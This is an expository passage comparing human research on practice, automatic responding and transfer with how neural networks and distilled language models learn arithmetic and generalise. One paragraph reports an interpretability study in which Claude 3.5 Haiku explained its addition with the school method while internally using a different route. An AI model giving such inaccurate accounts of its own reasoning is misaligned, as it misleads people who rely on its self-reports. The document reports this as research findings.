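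Those who think people remember the answers can reply that the smallest sums are the most practised and so the easiest to recall. Uittenhove and colleagues doubt that practice could have so large an effect. When one word is 50 times as common as another, people recognise it only about 15 milliseconds faster, but they answer 2 + 1 over 90 milliseconds faster than 2 + 4. This comparison isn't decisive, since recognising a word is different from recalling a sum. Still, the dispute shows that thousands of repetitions need not lead to pure memory, and that people may not know how they reach a quick answer.

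### What happens on an unpractised problem

The theories make different predictions for a problem of a familiar kind that the learner has never practised.

| Theory | What practice builds | Prediction for an unpractised problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instance theory | Separate memories of answers | She uses the algorithm at its original speed |
| Rickard's theory | One stronger memory for each problem, and faster steps for solving it | She uses the algorithm, with no general gain in speed |
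| ACT-R | Rules, some general and some for a single problem | She is fast if a general rule covers it, at least in the practised direction |
| Fast counting | A quick counting procedure | She is fast if the numbers are small enough |

Rickard's own results fall between these predictions. His students took about 13 seconds to calculate an answer at the start, and about 3.6 seconds on practised problems shortly before they stopped calculating. After training, they took about eight seconds on new problems. Roughly half of the improvement in calculation therefore carried over, although some of it may have come from no longer needing to consult the instruction sheet. They got 28% of the new problems wrong, compared with 2% of the practised ones. They also got 25% wrong when practised problems appeared in reverse, as in 4 # __ = 31, so they seem to have remembered the problems in one direction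 only.

A person who can't remember an answer can go back to counting, so forgetting mostly slows her down. A distilled model that has to answer immediately can't do this. If it has neither a remembered answer nor a fast procedure, it will get the problem wrong, as the internalized counting networks in the previous section often did.

### Memories and rules inside networks

A network can act like a table of remembered answers, even though every training example adjusts the same weights and none is stored separately. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. The arithmetic was modular, meaning that numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For division modulo 97, one network answered nearly all its training problems correctly within a thousand training steps, but took close to a million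 to do as well on the problems it hadn't seen. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a similar network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles. If a and b stand for rotations around a circle, the network can find their sum with identities such as

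cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a multiple of 2π/113, so that a full turn brings the numbers back to the start. This method works for pairs the network has never seen. It developed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers, and further training then removed the memorisation. The order is the reverse of Logan's, in which a person starts with a general method and accumulates answers. But the network had no method to begin with, unlike a model that can already write out its reasoning before researchers distil it.

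A network can also learn a shortcut that solves many new problems but isn't the intended rule. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained networks to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing out the steps. When the steps came in a fixed order, the networks learned to work through them internally and could solve unfamiliar problems. When the order varied, they tended to combine the numbers directly without keeping track of the variables.

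Suppose that x = 5 + 2 and y = x − 3. Adding up the signed numbers, 5 + 2 − 3, gives the correct answer of 4. But if y = 9 − x, the network needs the value of x, 7, to get 2, and adding up the numbers as written gives 16. Lin and colleagues found that networks did badly on problems where a variable comes after the minus sign, and that large language models had similar trouble when they answered without written reasoning. On a test set with few such problems, a network that uses this shortcut could appear to follow the rule.

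Larger models can also combine many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined several language models as they answered arithmetic questions and found a small set of neurons, the network's basic units, that each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron might make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, while another does the same for answers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron leaves many answers possible, but together they can pick out the correct one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and it is neither a single compiled procedure nor a separate memory for every sum.

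Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar mixture in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, and another works out the last digit from what amounts to a remembered fact: numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. A complete table of sums for numbers from 10 to 99 would need 8,100 entries, but a table of last digits needs only 100, so the model can use memorised pieces to answer a sum it has never seen.

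When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had presumably learned this explanation from human-written text, while training on arithmetic produced a different way of finding the answer. Its explanation is no more reliable as evidence of the method it used than an adult's belief that she remembered the answer to 3 + 2.

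## What must stay constant for a response to become automatic?

Remembering that C + 2 was E helps only if the answer is still E, as it always is in alphabet arithmetic. In the 1970s, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin wanted to know what happens when the correct response to the same item keeps changing, so they designed a search task that could be run with either fixed or changing responses.

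### Looking for a character in a rapid stream

In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), the participant studies a memory set of one to four characters to look for before each trial. She starts the trial, looks at a dot for half a second, and then sees 20 frames, one straight after another. Each frame is a square with four positions, each holding either a character or a meaningless pattern of dots. Half the trials contain one target, a character from the memory set. All other characters are distractors. She reports whether she saw a target.

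The researchers vary how long each frame lasts, how many characters it contains and how many are in the memory set. They call the product of the last two numbers the load. With four characters to remember and two in each frame, the load is eight, because the participant may need to make eight comparisons before the next frame arrives.

In consistent mapping, a character that is ever a target is never a distractor. In varied mapping, characters change roles from trial to trial. Two successive trials of each kind might look like this:

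| Trial | Consistent: memory set | Consistent: distractors | Varied: memory set | Varied: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 4, 8, 1 | K, G, J, C, M | M, J, D, G | C, F, H, K, L |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8, 3 | C, H, F, L, D | C, J, K, H | L, G, D, F, M |

A participant with varied mapping has to respond to D on the first trial and ignore it on the second. With consistent mapping, she can respond to any digit.

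Load made almost no difference under consistent mapping but a large difference under varied mapping. Even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

A simpler version of the task shows a single frame and measures how long people take to respond. *Degree of consistent training* (Schneider and Fisk, 1982) reports that with four characters in the memory set, each extra character on the screen added about 3 milliseconds under consistent mapping and 75 under varied mapping. Going from one character on the screen to four therefore added about 9 milliseconds under consistent mapping and 225 under varied mapping.

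Under varied mapping, people seemed to check characters one at a time and stop when they found a target. If the target is equally likely to turn up at any of N comparisons, finding it takes (N + 1)/2 comparisons on average, while deciding that there is no target takes all N. Each extra character should therefore add twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present, and it did, according to a review by Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*. Under consistent mapping, each extra character added about the same amount of time whether or not a target was present.

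Long practice didn't remove this delay. In a varied-mapping study by Kristofferson that Schneider and colleagues cite, each extra item in the memory set added between 36 and 37 milliseconds in the first five days of practice, and about the same after 26 days. People didn't get faster at comparing items, but they did get faster overall, presumably because parts of the task, such as pressing the button, stayed the same.

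### Swapping targets and distractors

In the original experiments, the consistent condition had an advantage besides consistency, because targets and distractors came from different categories. Some people looked for digits among letters, and others for letters among digits. People find it much easier to spot a number among letters than a letter among other letters, according to Psychology Software Tools, which distributes a version of the task.

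Shiffrin and Schneider therefore ran a consistent condition using only consonants. Two people searched for letters from B to L among letters from Q to Z, and two did the reverse. Each frame had two letters and lasted 200 milliseconds, and the memory set had four letters. At first they detected just over half of the targets, about as many as people with varied mapping did under similar conditions. They reached 90% after about 900 trials. They said they silently rehearsed the memory set for roughly the first 600 trials, then stopped and only glanced at it before each trial.

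After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two groups of letters. Although the participants knew about the swap, detection fell well below its first-day level, so practice had left them worse at the new task than people with no practice. They went back to rehearsing, and it took them about 2,100 trials to get back to 90% detection, more than twice as long as the original learning.

The effect was even stronger in four people who had already done about 20,000 trials of various kinds. Those who had always looked for letters among digits now had to look for digits among letters, and the others made the opposite switch. When a trial contained two targets, they detected both about 80% of the time before the switch and about 20% afterwards. They showed no clear sign of recovering automatic detection in 30 blocks of practice. All four had predicted that the switch would make no difference.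 Knowing the difference between digits and letters evidently wasn't enough to make detection automatic.

Shiffrin and Schneider argue that a consistently practised target comes to attract attention by itself, so after the swap the distractors attract attention instead of the new targets. A comparison in the same experiment supports this. When both the targets and the distractors were characters that people had practised as targets, performance was the same as before the switch, because neither kind had an advantage.

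### How much inconsistency is too much?

William James advised in 1890 that nobody should allow an exception until a new habit is secure, because one lapse undoes a great deal of practice. Schneider and Fisk tested a similar idea by varying how often a target letter also served as a distractor. Nine people looked for one letter at a time in frames of four. Each main letter was a target ten times per block of trials. One was never a distractor, and others were distractors on 5, 10 or 20 trials. Another group of letters represented varied mapping, with each letter a target nine times and a distractor 61 times.

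Consistency turned out to be a matter of degree. After 6,720 trials, people had improved most on the letter that was never a distractor. They improved slightly less on a letter that was a distractor five times, but the difference could have been due to chance. Improvement was about half as great for the letter that was a target and a distractor equally often. For the letter that was a distractor twice as often as a target, results were no better than for the varied letters. James's warning therefore seems too strict, at least for this task.

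These ratios don't give a general threshold. A distractor appeared in nearly every frame of a trial and a target in only one, so, as Schneider and Fisk point out, their 10-to-20 condition could equally count as 10 to 235. They suspect that what matters is how often a person actively examines a letter and rejects it, which would differ from one task to another.

A second experiment tested how much attention each letter still needed. The same nine people now looked mainly for one of the varied letters, but also had to report any of the four main letters. In the first five blocks, they detected the letter from the 10-to-20 condition only 5% of the time, which is close to chance. During training, they had practised ignoring this letter as well as finding it, but had still correctly detected it about 82% as often as the fully consistent one, so the amount of successful practice can't explain the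 result.

### Constant rules with changing items

Outside the laboratory, people seldom face exactly the same situation hundreds of times. A driver never meets the same traffic twice, yet much of her driving becomes automatic, so something other than the individual situation must be able to stay constant.

The constant element can be a category. Schneider and Fisk trained people to detect words from a category such as colours, then gave them new words from the same category. Schneider and colleagues report that 92% of the benefit carried over when measured by response time, and 70% when measured by detection under a heavy workload. The constant element can also be just one part of the task. In another experiment, people always looked for the same letter, but had to report its position on half the trials and the opposite position on the other half. They learned more slowly than people who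 always reported the letter's position, but eventually detected the letter just as well.

*Development and transfer of automatic processing* (1990) extends this to rules. People compared items with several features against one, two or three rules held in memory. They improved even when individual features didn't always call for the same response, as long as the features fitted consistently into a larger scheme. But their final performance still depended on the consistency of particular combinations. Anderson and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Their students learned rules about the times of sports events, and those who practised only on new examples still became fast at applying the rules.

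A constant grouping can also help without making the response automatic. Shiffrin and Schneider gave people two fixed groups of four consonants, such as G, M, F, P and C, N, H, D. On each trial, one group, chosen at random, supplied the targets and the other supplied the distractors. After 24 sessions, searching for four remembered letters was no harder than searching for two. People had apparently learned to check which group a letter belonged to, instead of comparing it with each letter they were remembering. They still had to search deliberately, because they couldn't tell from a letter's group whether to respond without knowing which group was the target on that trial.

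### Why both theories of practice need consistency

Instance theory and knowledge compilation disagree about what practice builds, but both imply that varied practice should help little. According to Logan's instance theory, consistency makes retrieved memories useful. Someone who has seen D as a target on 50 trials and as a distractor on 50 has 100 memories of it, and half of them contain the wrong response for any given trial. Even if she stores and retrieves them well, she is better off ignoring them and comparing D with the current memory set.

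Compilation fails at a different point. Suppose practice produces the rule "if D appears, respond". Under varied mapping this rule often causes errors, so in ACT-R its estimated chance of success falls and the slower method of checking continues to be selected. The rule "if D appears and D is in the memory set, respond" would always be right, but using it still requires holding the memory set in mind. It would presumably save some time without removing the effect of load.

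Strayer (1989), in *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity*, tested how much practised people still relied on the memory set. He inserted a distracting task between the memory set and the test item, which prevented rehearsal. With consistent practice, the effects of distraction and memory load shrank in step. Strayer takes this as strong support for memory-based theories. It shows that people stopped depending on what they were holding in mind, but a compiled rule that leaves out the memory set could have the same effect.

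### When a teacher model gives different answers

Under varied mapping, the memory set always determines whether an item such as D is a target. A network that receives both the memory set and the frame could therefore learn the task as an ordinary function of those two inputs, since the same inputs always have the same correct answer. For distillation, variation is more worrying when nothing in the student's input explains it.

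Chance is one cause. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a teacher may answer the same question differently on different runs. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to question x, and q(y | x) the probability that the student gives it. With enough sampled answers, standard training minimises

−Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x),

which is smallest when q equals p. The student therefore learns the teacher's whole spread of answers. If the teacher says that 17 × 16 is 272 on 60% of runs and makes various mistakes on the rest, a student that always gives its most probable answer will say 272 every time. It is then more reliable than a single run of its teacher.

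Inconsistent answers need not stop a network from learning the right response, which is an important difference from the search experiments. In Yu and colleagues' last-letter task, for example, the student scored 87.5% without the agreement filter and 98% with it. But the calculation assumes many answers to each question, and a training set may contain only one. The student can then average out errors only by learning what similar questions have in common. A large enough network may instead memorise the answers, including the wrong ones.

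Hidden information is a harder problem. Suppose that people ask an AI system which side of the road to drive on, and the teacher has a note of each person's country while the student doesn't. The teacher says "left" to someone in Britain and "right" to someone in France, and is correct both times. To the student, the same question has two conflicting answers. If h stands for the hidden note, the best it can learn is

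p(y | x) = Σ_h p(h | x) p(y | x, h),

which is an average over countries. If 70% of the training questions come from France, the student will learn to say "right" and be wrong for everyone in Britain. More data of the same kind won't help. The remedy is to include the country in the student's input, just as a person in the search task needs to see the memory set. The same applies when several teachers follow different conventions and the student can't tell whose answer it is learning.

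### What agreement can and can't filter out

Filtering by agreement, as Yu and colleagues did, reduces the random variation in a teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions. On 90 of them, it is right 70% of the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails. On the other ten, it makes the same mistake every time. A single attempt at each question gives about 63 correct answers and 37 wrong ones.

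Suppose the developers keep a question only if three attempts give the same answer. For each of the 90 questions, the chance of three correct attempts is 0.7³, or about 34%, so about 31 of them remain. All ten consistent mistakes remain too. The proportion of correct answers rises from 63% to about 76%, and the random errors are gone. But the consistent mistakes now make up 24% of the training set, up from 10%, and the developers have lost about two-thirds of the questions the teacher could sometimes answer. A majority vote would keep more of those questions, but it would also keep the ten mistakes.

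Checking for agreement doesn't reveal hidden information either. If the teacher has the same note about France on every attempt, it will answer "right" each time, and the answer will pass. To find the conflict, the developers would have to compare answers given with different notes.

The errors that survive filtering are also the easiest for a student to learn, because every example supports them. Yu and colleagues' mathematics training set had passed such a filter and still contained many wrong answers. Catching such mistakes takes a check that doesn't share the teacher's error, such as an answer key or a different solution method.

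## How far does a practised skill reach beyond the tasks practised?

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes an undergraduate, SF, who practised recalling random digits for more than 250 hours over two years. He listened to digits read out at one per second and repeated them in order. Each correct answer made the next list one digit longer, and each mistake made it one digit shorter. The number of digits he could repeat rose from about seven, which is average, to about 80, but he could still repeat only about seven random consonants.

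On the fourth day, SF told the researchers that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, his span jumped because he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages and dates for groups that can't be times, such as 896, which he remembered as a very old man of 89.6.

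Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, report a direct test of this method. Before SF had invented the other codes, they gave him lists that he couldn't turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20% from its average of 16 digits. When every group of digits made a good running time, it rose by more than 25%. Even without running times, his span was about 13 digits, so they weren't his only advantage.

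SF had also learned to plan, before a list began, how he would divide it into groups of three or four digits, and he later combined these into larger groups. Another trainee turned digits into dates and times of day but had no such plan, and she never got beyond about 18 digits. SF could presumably have divided a list of consonants in the same way, but the plan works only if each group is distinctive, and he had no stock of meanings for strings of consonants.

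A second runner learned SF's system and reached 68 digits, so the skill transferred more easily to another person who knew about running than to SF's own memory for letters.

### What two tasks have in common

Psychologists call the effect of practising one task on performance at another "transfer". In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice carries over only where two tasks share identical elements. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and then tested them on other shapes. People improved less on these than on rectangles, and some didn't improve at all. Those who did may have used something from their training, such as a remembered rectangle to compare with the new shape, or a habit of correcting for a tendency to guess too low.

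It is hard to say what counts as an element. Anderson notes that Thorndike was vague about this and that later readers took him to mean stimulus-response pairs. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Singley and Anderson instead treat production rules as the elements. Two tasks can then share many elements even if a person sees different things and presses different keys in each, as long as she pursues the same goals by the same steps.

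Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, tested this on people who had never used a computer. Some practised for two days with one line editor, a program that changes a document through typed commands, and then switched to another. The two programs had different commands but nearly the same structure, according to an analysis of their rules. On their first day with the second program, those who switched were almost as fast as others on their third day with it. They were significantly slower only at locating the line to change. The analysis had predicted this, because one program stepped through line numbers and the other searched for text.

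Everyone then moved to EMACS, which displays a whole screen of text and has a very different way of making changes. Anderson expected little transfer, and people who had used line editors were much slower than those who had used EMACS all along, but they were still faster than beginners. Anderson attributed this to practice in reading corrections marked on a page, since people who had spent four days retyping an edited text gained nearly as much.

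PRIMs' *Transfer Learning* puts the transfer from a line editor to EMACS at 63%, more than Singley and Anderson's models could fully explain. It describes a later theory that breaks production rules into smaller steps. The editors share many strings of these steps, which accounts for the result but also shows how flexible the idea of identical elements is. Researchers who can choose the elements after measuring the transfer can explain almost any amount of it. Anderson was aware of this danger and chose text editing partly because other researchers had already analysed it. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) used a stronger kind of test. It predicted training times for two similar screen editors from a model of their rules, and an experiment then confirmed the predictions.

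Singley and Anderson also tried to produce harmful transfer by rearranging the keys of EMACS. People who switched to the rearranged version after two days with the normal one were slower on their first day with it than people who had kept the normal keys, but much faster than they had been as beginners. When they returned to the normal keys two days later, they were no slower than people who had used those keys throughout, because the rearranged version had given them practice at most of the same rules. Shiffrin and Schneider's letter searchers, by contrast, did worse after their targets and distractors switched roles than they had with no practice. The editor users had far less practice and still chose each command deliberately, so they may have had no automatic response to interfere.

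### The same fact used the other way round

If skills transfer through shared production rules, practice at using a fact one way need not help a person use it another way. Anderson and McKendree's LISP experiment also tested this. People spent four days working out the results of LISP expressions. In evaluation problems, they saw an expression and worked out what list it would produce. In generation problems, they saw the starting lists and the result, and had to write the expression. Both kinds of problem use the same facts about LISP, but in ACT the rules for reading an expression differ from those for writing one.

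Accuracy at evaluation rose from 58% to 85% over the four days, while accuracy at generation, which people hardly practised, rose from 71% to 74%. The experiment probably understates how much practising evaluation helped generation. People took the first generation test at the end of the first day, so the measured gain leaves out any help they had already got from that day's practice. There were also only a few generation problems.

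Other evidence suggests that practice in one direction helps somewhat in the other, though less than direct practice. Anderson and colleagues' students, for example, were only slightly slower when they applied their rules about sports times in the unpractised direction. The slowdown seems larger when people have come to rely on remembered answers, as Rickard's students had.

Long practice may also narrow a skill. In *Diminishing Return in Transfer*, Taatgen writes that researchers generally believe transfer decreases with expertise. The paper models an arithmetic experiment in which the type of training affected transfer only after longer practice. One possible reason is that knowledge compilation produces rules as specific as the one for dialling Mary's number.

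### Do chess lessons help with mathematics?

Schools have often taught chess in the hope that it improves thinking in general. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons. Pupils who had the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on other tests, and the advantage was somewhat larger in mathematics than in reading.

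But most of the studies compared chess pupils with pupils who had their usual lessons. Any new activity with an enthusiastic instructor might raise scores for a while. To rule this out, researchers need an active control group, which does something equally new. Sala and Gobet found no study that combined random assignment, tests before and after, and both an active control group and one that had its usual lessons.

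They then ran two experiments, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the larger one, 233 third and fourth graders learned chess, learned checkers or did neither. After 25 hours of chess lessons, the groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem solving. A much larger English trial, *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016), covered 100 primary schools and found no benefit in mathematics a year after the lessons ended, even compared with ordinary teaching.

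*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) pools earlier meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music and chess. After correction for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average effect on abilities far from those trained was zero. This is strong evidence against general benefits from courses of the usual length. It is weaker evidence about the effects of playing chess seriously for years, because nobody assigns children at random to do that.

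### What can make a skill wider

Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (1986) argued in *Two Courses of Expertise* that practice can produce either routine or adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately but have trouble when the task changes. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can alter it or invent a new one. Hatano and Inagaki thought people are more likely to become adaptive experts if the task varies, if they can experiment without much penalty for failure, and if those around them value understanding as well as results. A cook who works with whatever is in season, for example, has more reason to learn what each step does than one who must make the same dish every evening.

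This was a theoretical proposal, and there is less direct evidence for it than for narrow transfer. Inagaki (1990) found that kindergarten children who had raised goldfish at home reasoned better about an unfamiliar animal, a frog, than those who hadn't. That is the kind of extension the theory describes. But the children's families had decided who kept goldfish, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

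In *Specific and Varied Practice of Motor Skill* (1978), Kerr and Booth tested the effect of variety more directly by having children throw beanbags at a target. Eight-year-olds who had practised from two and four feet away were more accurate from three feet than those who had practised only from three feet. Later experiments on movement have given mixed results, and in a 1990 critical review, van Rossum found little convincing support for a general advantage of varied practice. The evidence for varied practice is stronger for mental rules. Anderson and colleagues' students did better on new examples if they had practised with many examples instead of two.

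Explanation can also help a skill transfer. *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory* (Anderson and Schunn, 2000) discusses Max Wertheimer's lessons on the area of a parallelogram. Some children learned only to multiply base by height. Others also saw a construction that shows why this works, and they could then find the areas of other figures to which the formula applies. Anderson and Schunn regard this as consistent with identical elements, because the children who saw the construction spent longer learning additional facts, which they needed for the new figures.

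Their reply is reasonable, but in making it they concede that more practice with the formula wouldn't give pupils the same knowledge as the construction. A teacher who wants pupils to handle unfamiliar shapes should therefore spend the extra time on the construction. Anderson and Schunn also cite a finding that better physics students explain worked examples to themselves more carefully. This is weaker evidence, because able students may do this more often and would have done well anyway.

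### Imitating a stronger chatbot

A student model can also learn a great deal about its training examples and little beyond them. In early 2023, many developers tried to build a cheap equivalent of ChatGPT by training small open models on its replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in their training data.

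ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout were present in nearly every example, so the student could learn both from almost any example and use them everywhere. A fact about one historical figure was useful only for questions about that figure. The theory of identical elements would predict much the same pattern. Starting from a larger base model helped, but training on many more general conversations made little difference.

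These were weak models by present standards, and later results show that imitation wasn't the whole problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight model trained on written reasoning from a much stronger model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error scored 47.0%. The imitating model had seen how its teacher reached its answers, not just the style of those answers. But it had trained on a great deal of mathematics, so its score doesn't show how far the skill would reach into other subjects.

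### When the rules of the game change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce supplied answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model try for itself and strengthens whatever earns a reward. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of generalisation. In another task, the model learned to navigate streets with compass directions and was then tested on "left" and "right".

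| Task, with text input | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, changed rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, changed directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

SFT made the model almost useless at navigation under the changed rule, while RL improved its performance. RL's gain on the card problems was much smaller, and the model still failed 85% of them. RL also needed some supervised training first, to teach the model to give its answers in a usable form.

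The training examples also seem to affect how far a skill reaches, though the title suggests that the training method decides it. In the card game, the prompt told the model what each face card was worth, but this never changed during training, so a model could get every answer right while ignoring it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested whether this was the problem by varying the instructions during supervised training on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The models then handled unfamiliar instructions well. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped them with harder problems, such as those with five cards. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat the RL models used for comparison.

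Much of the narrowness that Chu and colleagues found therefore came from the training cases rather than from SFT itself. A person who had only played with face cards worth 10 might make the same mistake, at least for a few hands. RL seems to offer some protection when the training cases are too uniform, which is useful because developers rarely know in advance which feature of the task will change.

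### Correcting the student's own attempts

Training a student only on its teacher's text does create one limitation, because the student learns to continue the teacher's writing but in use has to continue its own. Suppose it is working out 17 × 16 and wrongly writes that 17 × 6 is 112. The teacher seldom makes this mistake, so the training examples contain hardly any cases of noticing it and recovering. More examples from the same teacher would add few such cases, since they would mostly show correct work.

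On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answer and having the teacher correct it token by token. Write q for the student's probabilities, p for the teacher's, and y_{<t} for what the student has written before token t. One common version minimises

E_{y∼q} [ Σ_t KL( q(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ p(· | x, y_{<t}) ) ],

where KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The important part is y∼q, which means that the student produces the text on which it trains. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. It resembles a driving lesson in which the instructor comments as the learner drives, whereas ordinary distillation is closer to watching the instructor drive.

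*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an 8-billion-weight model that scored 60% on a mathematics competition after supervised training on 400,000 examples. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation from a larger model raised its score to 70%. The result shows that the method is efficient, but not how far the skill extends beyond the practised tasks, because the model practised mathematics and was tested on mathematics.

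In another of the company's experiments, training a model on internal documents lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised the score to 83% without erasing what the model had learned from the documents.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model as its own teacher. The teacher copy has a worked demonstration in its prompt, while the student copy has to answer without one. This gave higher accuracy on the new tasks than supervised training on the same demonstrations, and the model lost much less of its old abilities. The method can work only if the model can already use a demonstration, so a weak model gains little from it.

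Keeping old abilities is different from applying a new one to other tasks. Practising digits presumably didn't harm SF's memory for letters, but it didn't improve it either. Most of the evidence for on-policy distillation concerns better performance on the trained task and less damage to other abilities. It doesn't yet show that a student taught this way will apply a new skill much more widely.

To find out why a distilled model is narrow, researchers have to change the cases and the method separately. If more varied cases fix the problem under the same method, as they did with the card game, the original training set was too uniform. If two models train on the same cases by different methods and only one handles new cases well, the method is at least partly responsible. Among Tsilivis and colleagues' counting networks, for example, those that wrote out every state handled unusual sequences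 far better than those that had learned to answer at once.

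## When does experience make fast judgement trustworthy?

A skilled person often has to act before anyone can check her judgement, and she may not notice that a case lies outside what she has practised. Two groups of psychologists have formed nearly opposite opinions of such professionals. One interviewed experts such as fire officers and was impressed by their judgement. The other compared experts with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well.

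### How fire officers choose

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how the officer in charge at a fire chooses between options when there may be only seconds to decide. Textbook methods, which list the options and score each one on several criteria, would take far too long. Klein's team expected officers to narrow the choice to two options, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). But *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that officers usually considered only one.

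The team interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They used what *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* calls the Critical Decision Method. The officers first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went through each point where an officer could have acted differently, asking what he had noticed, what else he could have done and how long he had taken. Officers seldom felt that they had made a decision. If they couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried.

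The interviews covered 156 decision points, and officers made about 78% of the decisions in less than a minute each. At 127 of the points (81%), they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They compared options at fewer than 12%.

Klein and his team called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An officer recognises a situation as typical and so knows what to aim for, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people usually do. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the usual action. If it seems to work, he gives the order. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he moves on to the next most typical action, so he never has to rank a list of options.

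One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling face down from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. He thought through his options in less than a minute. He first considered the standard harness, but it straps on from the front, and he could see that turning her over would be dangerous. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, tried to think of another way to use it, and then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind.

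Recognition also helps an officer notice when something is wrong. Another officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but it had less effect than he expected, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

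These interviews are better evidence of how officers decide than of how well they decide. The ladder belt, for example, was too big for the woman, who slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Klein and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether decisions were correct. They relied on officers' memories of unusual incidents, and they didn't formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

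Interviews can nevertheless uncover knowledge that experts can't at first put into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't say how. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified several signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training course.

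### When formulas do better

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists, who predicted things such as whether a patient would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

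A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons of formulas with professionals' judgement, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better in 63, the professionals were better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. But in the few later studies that compared diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgement, the rules rarely did better, and much of the difference came from how readily each classified a patient as ill.

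Lewis Goldberg's study from 1970 bears most directly on distillation. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The test gave 11 scores, x_1 to x_11, and for each clinician Goldberg found the weights that made

w_0 + w_1x_1 + … + w_11x_11

match that clinician's verdicts as closely as possible. The formula learned nothing from the patients' true diagnoses. Yet on new cases, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgement it imitated.

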